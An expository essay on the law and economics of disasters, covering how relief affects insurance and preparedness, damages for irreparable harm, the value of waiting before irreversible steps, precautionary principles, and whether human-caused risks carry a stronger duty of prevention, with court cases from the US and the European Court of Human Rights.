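FEMA's head told emergency managers that states "must have the appropriate financial reserves", and the agency turned down household aid after the Texas floods of 2026. A few weeks later, the president approved the aid on appeal. The appeal may have contained new evidence, so one reversal doesn't prove that no government can hold to a refusal, but states that saw it have less reason to build up reserves. FEMA's criteria may weaken that reason further because they include a state's ability to pay and how much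 insurance people have, so a state that prepares well may find it harder to get help.

Faure cites a 1991 article by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, *Incentives and Government Relief for Risk*, which compares relief with insurance. People usually pay no premium for relief, so it can't reward care with a lower one. Kaplow argues that relief does harm even when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are. Insurers then leave part of each loss uncovered to give customers a reason to be careful, and relief that covers that part removes the reason.

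Suppose an insurer covers 80 percent of the $300,000 flood loss and leaves the family to pay $60,000. For $2,000, the family could raise its electrical equipment and seal its walls, which would cut the chance of that damage from 10 percent to 5 percent. The family would do this work because it would save them $3,000 in expected losses. If the government promised to pay half of the $60,000, the saving would fall to $1,500 and the family wouldn't do the work, even though it would prevent $15,000 of expected damage.

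Kaplow's argument is strongest where people can buy good insurance, and it is less persuasive for technological disasters. A family living near a plant may not know what the plant stores, and can do little to make it safer. American home insurance also generally excludes nuclear accidents. Relief would then cover losses that the family never chose to leave uninsured, and it would discourage few precautions, because the family had few to take.

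A government can avoid the dilemma by stopping people from taking the risk, for instance by banning houses on the flood plain. Kydland and Prescott noted that people build there only if the law lets them. The same reasoning applies to dangerous plants. A government that will pay part of the cost of an accident has some reason to regulate them, because it has a financial interest in how carefully the operator behaves.

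### Do people and politicians respond?

Carolyn Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky (2018), in *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Flood Insurance?*, tested whether relief leads people to insure less. A severe flood brings more aid but also frightens people into buying insurance, so they isolated the effect of aid by using differences in aid that came from politics rather than from the damage. Household grants reduced the average coverage people bought the next year by about $4,000 to $5,000, but had no clear effect on how many people bought a policy. Federal loans had no clear effect on either.

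Relief seems to crowd out some insurance, but not much. For a home with $250,000 of coverage, the reduction is 2 percent or less. The result for the number of policies is harder to interpret because the government requires some grant recipients in flood-prone areas to buy insurance, which could hide a tendency to drop it.

Very few Americans have flood insurance. The Los Angeles Times' *Millions facing flood risks lack coverage as federal insurance costs climb* (2026) cites an Associated Press analysis which found that 2.4 percent of properties had a federal policy, while 8.4 percent faced severe or extreme flood risk. The number of policies had fallen by about 500,000 in five years, and higher prices were a big reason. Outdated flood maps also leave many people unaware of the danger. GAO's *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It* (2026) reports that 86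 percent of high-risk properties have no flood insurance. The expectation of disaster relief may also discourage people from buying insurance, particularly if they overestimate how generous that relief is. Florida's emergency management director has urged insurers to make clear to customers that FEMA will not cover all their losses.

The evidence on politicians is more worrying. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with their votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

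The $15 estimate is less certain than the finding about voters. It depends on comparing damage in places that received different amounts of preparedness money, and officials don't choose those places at random. For *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), the US National Institute of Building Sciences instead modelled how much damage, disruption, injury and death various measures would prevent over the life of a building.

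| Measure | Estimated saving per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Federal mitigation grants, all hazards | $6 |
| Federal grants against river floods | $7 |
| Federal grants against wind | $5 |
| Federal grants against earthquakes or wildfires | $3 |
| Adopting modern building codes | $11 |

These figures are averages, and the next dollar could save less because governments may already have done much of the most valuable work. Both studies still suggest that the United States spends too little on preparing for natural hazards. Even a project that saved only $2 for each dollar spent would be worth doing, but presidents have little electoral reason to look for one.

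### From floods to technological disasters

The finding about voters probably applies to technological disasters too. Someone whose house stayed dry may never learn that a levee saved it, and someone who lives near a plant is even less likely to credit an inspector with preventing an explosion. But people can usually blame someone for a technological disaster. Voters might punish a government that had failed to inspect the plant. That would give governments more reason to act beforehand, an effect that data on floods and storms can't measure.

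Estimates of the savings from mitigation are harder to apply to new technologies. Engineers can estimate what a levee is worth from long records of river levels and flood damage. A new technology has no such record, and often no proven precaution either. A dollar spent on precautions might save much less than a dollar spent on levees, because regulators may guess wrong about what works, or much more, because accidents, unlike hurricanes, can be prevented entirely.

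Data on relief after technological disasters are also scarce. The Congressional Research Service analyzed household grants made after 535 disasters, only one of which was a dam or levee break. The average grant after that break exceeded $10,000, about three times the overall average, but a single case is weak evidence of what victims of the next one would receive.

Natural hazards have no operator. A hurricane doesn't become more likely because FEMA will pay for the damage, but an industrial accident may if the company expects the government to deal with the consequences. Studies of floods can show how relief affects householders and voters, and they find a small effect on insurance, but they can't show how it affects a company deciding whether to spend $50 million a year on safety. Faure therefore recommends insurance that people buy for themselves against natural disasters, and liability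 where an identifiable operator contributed to the risk.

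## Harm that money cannot repair

Damages, insurance and disaster relief all pay people after a loss, but money cannot repair every loss. A person who has died cannot use the money. No amount paid by the company at fault can bring back an extinct species. After the collapse of civilisation or human extinction, there would be no court to order a payment, and perhaps nobody to make or receive one.

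These losses, all called irreparable, affect deterrence differently. Damages for a death can still make a company careful, whether the money goes to the family or to the state.

Liability can also deter a company from destroying a habitat, but only if someone has the right to sue and a court puts a price on the loss. Governments can act as trustees for nature, as they did when they collected damages from Exxon after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But a species usually has no market price, and many of the people who would miss it are not yet alive. If the court sets damages too low, the company will still have a reason to take some care, but it will take too little.

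Liability cannot deter a catastrophe that would leave no courts to award damages. Suppose a laboratory could spend $50 million a year to cut the yearly chance that it causes human extinction from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. However high a legislature set the damages, this precaution would save the laboratory nothing on lawsuits, because no one would be left to sue. Its managers would have some reason to be careful, since they would die too, but selfish managers would count only their own lives. If 100 managers and investors each valued their lives at $10 million, the precaution would be worth $100,000 a year to them. At the same value per life, it would be worth $8 trillion a year to the world's 8 billion people. The law could make the laboratory pay for the risk only by charging for it in advance, as Trout's proposed fee for AI developers is meant to do.

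### What a death costs

In American courts, damages for a death mainly replace what the victim would have provided to the family, such as income and care. Most states award nothing for what the life was worth to the victim. A company that is at fault for the death of a retired person with no dependants may therefore pay very little.

Regulators base the value of preventing a death on what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work in return for $1,000. On average, one more of them will die, and together they receive $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. The figure applies only to small risks, and few people would agree to die for that sum.

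*Dollars and Death* (2005), by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, compares how regulators and courts value a death. Regulators count the victim's own loss but ignore the losses of dependants, while courts in most US states do the opposite. The courts' approach can leave companies with too little reason to prevent deaths. Suppose a $60,000 safety device would cut the chance of a death by one percentage point. At $10 million per life, the device is worth $100,000. If a court would award only $3 million, the device saves the company $30,000 in expected damages, so the company does not buy it.

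Courts have some reason to award a family $3 million rather than $10 million for a parent's death. A parent whose family would need $3 million would not normally buy $10 million of life insurance, so $3 million may be the right compensation even though it is too little to deter the company. A court could both compensate the family and deter the company by ordering it to pay $10 million, with $3 million going to the family and $7 million to the state.

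### Stopping the harm first

A court can also issue an injunction ordering someone to stop a dangerous activity before it does any harm. Courts normally refuse to do this if money could make up for the harm later. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the United States Supreme Court listed four conditions for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial. The people asking for it must show that they are likely to win their case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest.

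Environmental groups sued to limit the navy's use of sonar off southern California because they believed it injured whales. The lower courts thought a possibility of irreparable harm was enough for an injunction, but the Supreme Court required it to be likely. It lifted the limits the navy had challenged, mainly because it gave more weight to the navy's need to train. In a 1987 case about oil exploration off Alaska, the Court had observed that money can seldom make up for environmental damage, but it refused an injunction because it thought the exploration was unlikely to cause such damage.

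This test works poorly for rare disasters. In the running example, a plant without the precaution has a 2 percent chance each year of a $10 billion accident. If the trial were a year away, the neighbours could not show that an accident was likely before then, even though the expected harm in the meantime would be $200 million.

As a federal judge, Richard Posner proposed a different test in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant the preliminary injunction if

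P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Here P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. Suppose the neighbours have an even chance of winning, and closing the plant for a year would cost its owner $80 million. If the court values the neighbours' risk at $200 million, the left side is 0.5 × $200 million, or $100 million, and the right side is 0.5 × $80 million, or $40 million, so the court grants the order.

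Courts are especially wary of lawsuits over unlikely catastrophes. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against American involvement in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The plaintiffs feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, but the court held that a speculative fear did not entitle them to sue. Physicists had strong reasons to think the collider was safe, since cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and Moon at higher energies for billions of years. The result was probably right, but the same reasoning could block lawsuits by people with better evidence of a small risk.

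A statute can stop courts from weighing costs. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, the snail darter, because the Endangered Species Act did not let the Court weigh the fish's survival against the dam's value. Congress exempted the dam the next year. The fish survived in other rivers. Biologists had moved some there and later found more. In 2025 a team of biologists concluded that the snail darter was not a separate species.

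### The value of waiting

Relevant facts often emerge only with time, so it can be better to learn more before taking a step that nobody can reverse. Economists trace this idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they do not mind risk.

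Suppose a new technology yields benefits of 10 a year for two years, but has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, in which case using it causes an irreversible loss of 150. Using it now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5, which is better than never using it. But if a year of research would reveal whether it is safe, society could do better by waiting and using it in the second year only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

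Waiting gives up a year of benefits but is still worth 4 more than the better of the two choices available now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the value of waiting as this difference.

This result holds only if society learns something by waiting. If it knew no more after a year, using the technology would then bring a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 15, so society would leave it unused and waiting would be worth nothing. Starting at once would have brought a gain of 5.

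For waiting to be better, the loss must also be irreversible. Suppose the loss were 75 a year and people could stop it by switching the technology off. They could use the technology for a year and continue only if it proved safe. That would be worth 10 − 7.5 + 9 = 11.5, more than the 9 from waiting. The loss must also be large enough. If it were 100 instead of 150, immediate use would be worth 10 and waiting would still be worth 9. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's reminder that an irreversible action may still be the right one.

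It is hard to say how often the value of waiting changes real decisions. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that this value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. The chapter found few other estimates.

### When only use can teach

Researchers can often find out what a forest contains without cutting it down. But Fisher and Hanemann discuss cases in which people can learn only by going ahead with development, such as drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. In these cases, the chance to learn strengthens the case for some development. How much development depends on how large a trial must be to produce any information.

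In the example, suppose people could try the technology at a tenth of its full scale, with a tenth of the benefit and possible loss. The trial would yield a benefit of 1 and cause 1.5 in expected harm. If it revealed whether the technology was safe, the second year would be worth 9, for a total of 8.5, which is nearly as good as learning by research alone. But if even a small trial could cause the whole loss of 150, it would be worse than full use, because it would carry the same risk for less benefit.

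Biologists combined waiting with small trials in the 1970s. In 1974 a group of leading scientists called for a pause in some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In 1975, at a conference at Asilomar, California, biologists agreed that most of the work could resume under containment. The US government issued strict guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience made the feared dangers look less likely.

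### Sunstein's two principles

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) turned the value of waiting into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. In the example, a government should be willing to pay at most 4 for the chance to wait and learn.

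Cass Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle has weaker and stronger forms. Under the mildest, regulators take the full expected harm of an unlikely catastrophe seriously. Under a stronger form, they add a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. The strongest form applies when nobody can assign probabilities, and regulators then choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin.

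Maximin can mean forgoing large gains when people have some idea of the probabilities. If the technology in the example yielded 70 a year, using it now would be worth 125. Its worst outcome would still be a net loss of 10, so maximin would ban it. Sunstein would therefore confine the rule to narrow circumstances. He has also long criticised broader versions of the precautionary principle, because a ban may itself create serious risks, and a principle that forbids all serious risks would then forbid the ban too.

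### Posner's price for extinction

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner argued that governments should apply cost-benefit analysis even to human extinction. One of his examples was a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which some feared might create matter that would destroy the Earth. He put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered very conservative. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 10 million a year, the expected cost was $60 million a year, so the accelerator's benefits had to exceed its ordinary costs by at least that much.

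Whether an experiment is worth a small risk of human extinction depends heavily on the dollar value placed on each life. Posner's figure came to about $100,000 for each person then alive. At $10 million each for 8 billion people, an annual risk of 1 in 10 million would mean an expected loss of $8 billion a year, more than almost any single experiment could be worth. Neither figure includes people who might have lived later.

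Posner also worked backwards from spending when nobody knew the probability of a disaster. Suppose a government spends $6 million a year to remove a risk of extinction. If extinction is valued as a $600 trillion loss, that spending makes sense only if the yearly risk is at least 1 in 100 million. If scientists think the risk is ten times higher, the government could justify spending up to ten times as much. This method forces officials to defend the probability their budget implies, although it doesn't reveal the true one.

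### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis needs an expected loss that settles on some figure as analysts include less and less likely disasters. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that it may not settle when the probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly. The effect depends on whether the damage grows faster than the probability falls. For example, if each disaster is a tenth as likely as the one before but does twenty times the damage, it adds twice as much to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit.

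| Yearly chance | Damage, growing fivefold | Expected loss | Damage, growing twentyfold | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million | $200 billion | $200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $250 billion | $25 million | $4 trillion | $400 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.25 trillion | $12.5 million | $80 trillion | $800 million |

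Expected losses add up to no more than $200 million if damage grows fivefold from each row to the next, however far the table continues. If damage grows twentyfold instead, the total has no limit, and the least likely disasters account for most of it.

Weitzman thought that new kinds of catastrophe tend to have fat tails because, with so little data, nobody can rule out that the true range of outcomes is much wider than it appears. He also made the standard assumption that the harm from losing consumption (the goods and services people use) grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, fat tails and this assumption imply that the expected benefit of saving a little extra consumption for the future is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

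For illustration, the economist Martin Weitzman put the chance that global warming would eventually exceed 10°C at about 5 percent, and 20°C at about 1 percent, though he called these estimates extremely crude. To keep the expected loss finite, he put a finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, similar to the value of a statistical life. But the recommended policy then depends heavily on that value, and nobody knows how to measure it.

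Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the dismal theorem needs very strong assumptions, and used a simpler version to show this. Suppose that near zero, the probability of each level of consumption c is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Let the harm from having only c be proportional to c^(1−α), where a larger α means people are more averse to very low consumption. Multiplying the two gives c^(k+1−α), and the total expected harm is finite only if k + 2 − α is greater than zero. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, the result is −0.5 and the expected harm is infinite. With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, it is 1 and the expected harm is finite, so a fat tail alone is not enough to produce the dismal theorem.

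Nordhaus also objected to the assumption of limitless harm. Under it, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number thousands of digits long. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He looked at ancient climates and past collapses in consumption, and found no sign of tails fat enough for the theorem to apply to climate change. Such historical evidence is weaker for a technology that has no precedent.

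His most useful objection for choosing between prevention and payment is that the theorem doesn't consider what a policy would achieve. An asteroid might threaten unlimited harm, but there would be no reason to spend money trying to deflect it if nobody could. A regulator needs to know how far a precaution would reduce the risk as well as how bad the disaster could be.

The two economists agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Nordhaus accepted that unlikely disasters can matter greatly even when the expected loss is finite. Corey Dethier argues that they differed more over which possibilities policymakers should consider than over evidence or theory.

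### No second try

Most safety rules developed through trial and error, as engineers and regulators learned from accidents. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this cannot work for existential risks, because people cannot learn from an accident that leaves no survivors. He defined these risks as threats to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. Societies also have no experience of such a disaster, so their habits and institutions may not suit it. He concluded that people have to foresee these disasters and act before the first one happens.

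A small trial could cause the whole loss, but people may be able to learn without running it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Smaller accidents can also teach people about larger ones that have the same causes. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest when a danger appears without warning from theory or near misses.

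He thought trial and error was useful for some risks. After a plant explosion that kills hundreds of people, survivors can still find out what went wrong and change the rules for other plants.

### The costs of caution

Precaution can cause irreversible losses too. Suppose the technology in the example is a treatment, and some patients will die if they have to wait a year for it. If those deaths add a loss of 5, the value of waiting falls from 9 to 4, and immediate use, which is still worth 5, becomes the better choice.

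Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, and electricity prices rose as it burned more imported fuel. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that the higher prices led people to use less electricity, which increased deaths in cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. Their estimate leaves out the risk of another accident, so it does not show that the shutdown was a mistake, but officials who considered only that risk would have overlooked a large number of deaths.

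Both acting on climate change and waiting can cause irreversible losses. According to the OECD chapter, waiting can avoid unrecoverable spending, but greenhouse gases build up in the meantime. The prospect of learning more later can therefore be a reason for or against regulating now, depending on whether the harm or the remedy is harder to reverse.

Another objection is that tiny probabilities could justify almost any restriction if the possible loss is large enough. In a 2013 article, Bostrom estimated that Earth could support at least 10 quadrillion future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. A regulator could use that arithmetic to justify banning a useful technology on little more than a guess. Bostrom had described a similar problem in 2009, in a story about a mugger who persuades the philosopher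 Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an ever larger reward.

Nobody has a fully satisfying answer to this problem. Limiting the value assigned to any outcome keeps remote chances of enormous harm from dominating the calculation, but any particular limit looks arbitrary. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is simpler, but many small risks could then add up unnoticed. A ban also carries remote risks, because the banned technology might have prevented some other catastrophe, and nobody can reliably tell which of two one-in-a-trillion chances is larger.

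Many risks are larger than that. At Posner's price for human extinction, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of it has an expected cost of $60 billion a year. If scientists had good evidence for such a risk and a regulator could halve it for $1 billion, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support spending the money.

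## Whether human causation strengthens the duty to prevent

If an asteroid and a laboratory are equally likely to cause human extinction, and the two risks cost the same to reduce, a government following cost-benefit analysis would spend the same on both. Yet many people think that a government has a stronger duty to act against the laboratory. Of the four separate arguments for this view, some justify prevention and others only compensation.

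### Stopping the danger at its source

A government can stop a chemical plant from exploding by closing it, but it can only prepare for an earthquake, by strengthening buildings and training rescuers. Suppose a city faces a 1 percent chance each year of an earthquake and the same chance of an explosion, and either would do $10 billion of harm. If stronger buildings would halve the damage from the earthquake, they would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. Closing the plant would prevent the full $100 million. If the plant is worth $30 million a year to its owner and customers, closing it would leave society $70 million a year better off.

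This argument supports prevention because it concerns how much prevention can achieve, but it depends on whether people can control the danger, not on whether they caused it. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, a natural disease, and in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. No single government, however, can stop the world's greenhouse gas emissions, although people cause them. Stopping a human activity also means losing its benefits, whereas a natural event such as an earthquake usually has none to lose. If the plant were worth $150 million a year, closing it would do more harm than good.

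### Who gains and who bears the risk

A plant owner profits from an activity that endangers other people, whereas nobody profits from causing an earthquake. This is the problem of externalities again, viewed as a matter of fairness as well as waste. In the running example, a plant that earns $200 million a year and takes the $50 million precaution still imposes $100 million of expected harm a year. If that harm falls on 100,000 households, the owner could pay each of them $1,000 a year for bearing the risk and still make $50 million.

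It is unfair for a plant's owner to profit while nearby households bear the risk. Most of that unfairness would disappear if the households freely accepted compensation, although the plant would be just as dangerous. So this argument mainly justifies compensation. It justifies prevention only where compensation fails, for instance because the owner can't pay, the households have no real chance to refuse, or money can't repair the loss. The argument is also weaker where the people at risk share the gains, as when a plant provides most of a town's jobs. And it applies to some natural hazards too, since a developer who sells houses on a flood plain profits while the buyers bear the risk of flooding.

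### A claim not to be harmed

People have a right not to be injured by others, and on many accounts of government the state exists largely to enforce such rights. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. Ordering a plant to install safety valves easily passes this test, but forbidding a family to build on a flood plain needs another justification if the family would endanger only itself.

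This argument does support prevention, because a claim not to be killed is different from a claim to be paid for a death. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why a state shouldn't let people violate others' rights as long as they compensate the victims afterwards. One of his answers was that people would live in fear. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you, you would be afraid even if the payment was generous, and you would get nothing for that fear if nobody ever attacked you.

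But a claim against every risk would forbid driving and most industry, so a regulator can't use the claim alone to decide how much risk is too much. Nozick thought a state could ban some risky activities if it compensated the people the ban disadvantaged.

A deeper difficulty is that the claim is against the plant's owner, not the government. When a plant explodes, the owner has harmed people and the government has failed to protect them, as it also does when a flood breaks through a neglected levee. The human cause explains why the government may restrain the owner and make it pay for precautions, but it doesn't show that the government should try harder to prevent a death from an explosion than a death from a flood. Most people expect a government to protect them from both, though the difference would be large for someone who thinks a state may only protect people from each other and so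 may not maintain levees.

### What a government permits

A government that has licensed, promoted or owned a dangerous activity has helped to create the risk. It therefore has its own duty to prevent harm by supervising the activity, and to help pay compensation if its supervision fails. It has these duties even if it is immune from lawsuits, as the US government was after the Texas City disaster.

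How far a government's responsibility reaches depends on what counts as permission. A government that licensed a reactor and capped its owner's liability clearly shares responsibility for an accident there. If failing to forbid something were enough, governments would share responsibility for the results of everything legal, but if only a formal licence counted, a government could escape responsibility by never regulating. It seems better to ask what the government knew about the danger and what it could have done, and courts in Europe have moved towards this test.

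### How the European Court of Human Rights draws the line

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty covering most of Europe, protects the right to life. Its court reads this as a duty to protect people as well as a ban on killing them.

In April 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the waste buried about ten slum houses below it. Thirty-nine people died, according to the environmental news service edie. Nine of them were relatives of one resident, Maşallah Öneryıldız. An expert report had warned nearly two years earlier that the tip had no protection against such an explosion.

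In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that states must protect life in any activity, public or private, and must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous ones. The judges accepted that a state doesn't have to do the impossible, but thought that a gas-extraction system at the rubbish tip could have been effective without costing too much. They also made the argument from permission, saying that the duty was especially clear because the authorities had set up and authorised the tip.

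The European Court of Human Rights also held that compensation was not enough. A Turkish court had awarded Öneryıldız damages, which he had not received, and had given two mayors suspended fines worth about €9.70. If officials knowingly fail to deal with a deadly danger, a state may violate the right to life by not prosecuting them, even if the victims have other remedies.

*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned a natural danger. In July 2000 mudslides killed eight people in the Caucasus town of Tyrnauz. A mudslide the year before had damaged the town's protective dam, and a state institute had repeatedly asked the authorities to repair it or at least set up observation posts. They did neither. The European Court of Human Rights said that states deserve more leeway in dealing with natural events than with dangerous human activities. It still found that Russia had violated the right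 to life, because the danger was well known and the authorities had done nothing about it before the 2000 mudslides.

The cause of the disaster mattered more for property than for lives. In the Istanbul explosion case, the judges required the authorities to do everything in their power to protect homes as well as lives. In the mudslide case, they required only reasonable measures to protect homes. They found no violation over the ruined flats, partly because it was unclear how much damage a repaired dam would have prevented. They added that lawsuits may not be the best response to a large disaster, and that a government may reasonably put emergency aid for everyone first.

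In Italy, private criminals caused much of the harm by illegally dumping, burying and burning waste for decades in a part of the Campania region where 2.9 million people live. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a parliamentary commission reported in 1996 that the authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988. The state had not authorised any of it, so the court based the state's responsibility on what the authorities had known and how little they had done, and found a violation of the right to life.

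Residents did not have to prove that the waste had made them ill. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, explains that a sufficiently serious and ascertainable risk to life was enough, and that uncertainty about the effect on a particular person did not remove the duty to protect. Under the usual tort rule, a resident would have lost if the waste probably had not caused their cancer. The judges gave Italy two years to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and inform the public. But Heri points out that this order came after decades of inaction.

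### The American Constitution

In the United States, a human cause gives people much less of a constitutional claim to protection. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a state generally has no constitutional duty to protect people from private violence. The case concerned Joshua DeShaney, a small boy in Wisconsin whose father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received reports of the abuse.

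Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the clause at issue was meant to "protect the people from the state" (Education Week, 1989). Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that "inaction can be every bit as abusive of power as action". In his view, the state had taken on a duty to the boy by creating an agency to protect children.

American law distinguishes harm that the state causes from harm that it allows, so in this respect it treats a leak from a private plant like an earthquake. Officials who cause harm themselves can face constitutional claims. In 2014, officials switched the city of Flint, Michigan, to river water that corroded its lead pipes. Five years later, a federal appeals court let residents pursue a claim that some of the officials had violated their constitutional right to bodily integrity.

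*DeShaney* limits what people can demand under the Constitution, but it doesn't stop Congress from regulating private plants or settle whether Congress has a moral duty to do so.

### Harm across borders

International law includes a duty to prevent cross-border harm, but only harm from human activities. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal ordered Canada to pay for the damage and, in 1941, set controls on the smelter's future emissions. Iceland did not break this duty in 2010 when ash from one of its volcanoes grounded flights across Europe, because human activity had not caused the eruption.

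States have since agreed on steps to take before harm occurs. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government must assess how certain hazardous projects could affect neighbouring countries, and consult those countries, before it approves the projects. Faure notes that the convention has no rules on liability or compensation. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, proposed that states require prior authorisation for any activity that risks significant harm across a border. It counted a low probability of disastrous harm as such a risk, so an operator could not avoid the rule by showing that an accident was unlikely.

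In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, applied the duty to climate change. It advised that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their control from causing significant harm to the climate. The standard is due diligence, which requires a state to make a proper effort but not to guarantee the result. A state may fall short by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, or by failing to regulate private companies.

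A state that breaks this duty may also owe compensation, but only if the link between its failure and the loss is sufficiently direct and certain. An island whose coast floods would find it hard to trace the damage to one country's emissions, but could much more easily show that the country had failed to regulate its power stations. As with the waste in Campania, the duty to prevent is easier to establish than the duty to pay. Neither duty is easy to enforce against a powerful state, and the court's opinion is not binding.

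A government's duty to neighbours covers only human activities, but its duty to its own residents may be broader. Frattaroli (2014), in *A State's Duty to Prepare, Warn, and Mitigate Natural Disaster Damages*, found that no such duty had been definitively established for natural disasters, although the Tyrnauz judgment comes close to establishing one in Europe. In 2016 the International Law Commission proposed that every state should have a duty to reduce the risk of both natural and human-caused disasters.

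### How natural is a natural disaster?

If no disaster is truly natural, as Farber suggests, the distinction between natural and human-caused disasters is in doubt. Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued in *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters* (1976) that disasters had become more frequent and deadly, above all in poor countries, although nature had not changed enough to explain this. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable, for example because poverty forced them to live on dangerous land. Weinstein thought that even famine and pestilence were probably due as much to human folly as to nature.

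Natural and technological disasters still differ, because an earthquake would happen even if nobody lived nearby, while a chemical leak requires a chemical plant. But a government that lets people build weak houses on a fault line has helped cause the earthquake deaths there, so the argument from permission applies to that government too.

Many disasters are hard to classify as natural or human-made. Faure mentions rivers that can hold less water because engineers have altered them, and drilling that might set off a flow of mud. In May 2006, mud began erupting near a gas exploration well in East Java, Indonesia, and it eventually drove tens of thousands of people from their homes. Many geologists blamed the drilling, while the company blamed an earthquake two days earlier. The cause mattered much more for deciding who should pay than for working out how to keep the mud away from the next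 village.

In August 2001 heavy rain filled a reservoir near Vladivostok, Russia, and the operators released water that flooded homes downstream. In *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights treated the reservoir as a dangerous man-made facility and found that Russia had violated the residents' property rights as well as their right to life. The owners of the flats in Tyrnauz had lost their property claim, although in both places the authorities had mismanaged structures built to hold back water or mud. The results may differ partly because of the evidence, since the release of water was an obvious cause of the flooding.

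The distinction between human-caused and natural disasters is more useful for deciding whether lawsuits can work, but even there it isn't fully reliable. Faure puts terrorism in a separate category because terrorists are human, but victims usually can't find them or make them pay.

### A natural pandemic and an engineered one

Suppose a natural pandemic and an engineered one each have a 1 percent yearly chance of killing 10 million people. Spending $1 billion a year on preventing either one would cut its chance by a tenth, saving 10,000 lives a year on average. A government that could afford only one of these programmes would have little reason to choose the one against the engineered pandemic just because someone would be to blame for it, since the victims of the natural pandemic would lose just as much.

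Some people think a wrongful death is worse than a natural one because it adds a wrong to the loss. That could decide the choice when a government could save equally many people either way, but it is hard to believe it could do much more. Suppose the same money could save 10,000 people from an engineered pandemic or 20,000 from a natural one. A government that chose to save the 10,000 would be treating each of their lives as worth at least twice as much as each of the others.

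Much of the preparation for a pandemic would help whether its cause was natural or human. Scientists still disagree about whether covid-19 came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident, but the vaccines work equally well either way. The cause does affect which other measures are available, because a government can license laboratories, inspect them and charge them for the risk they create, but can't regulate wild animals in this way.

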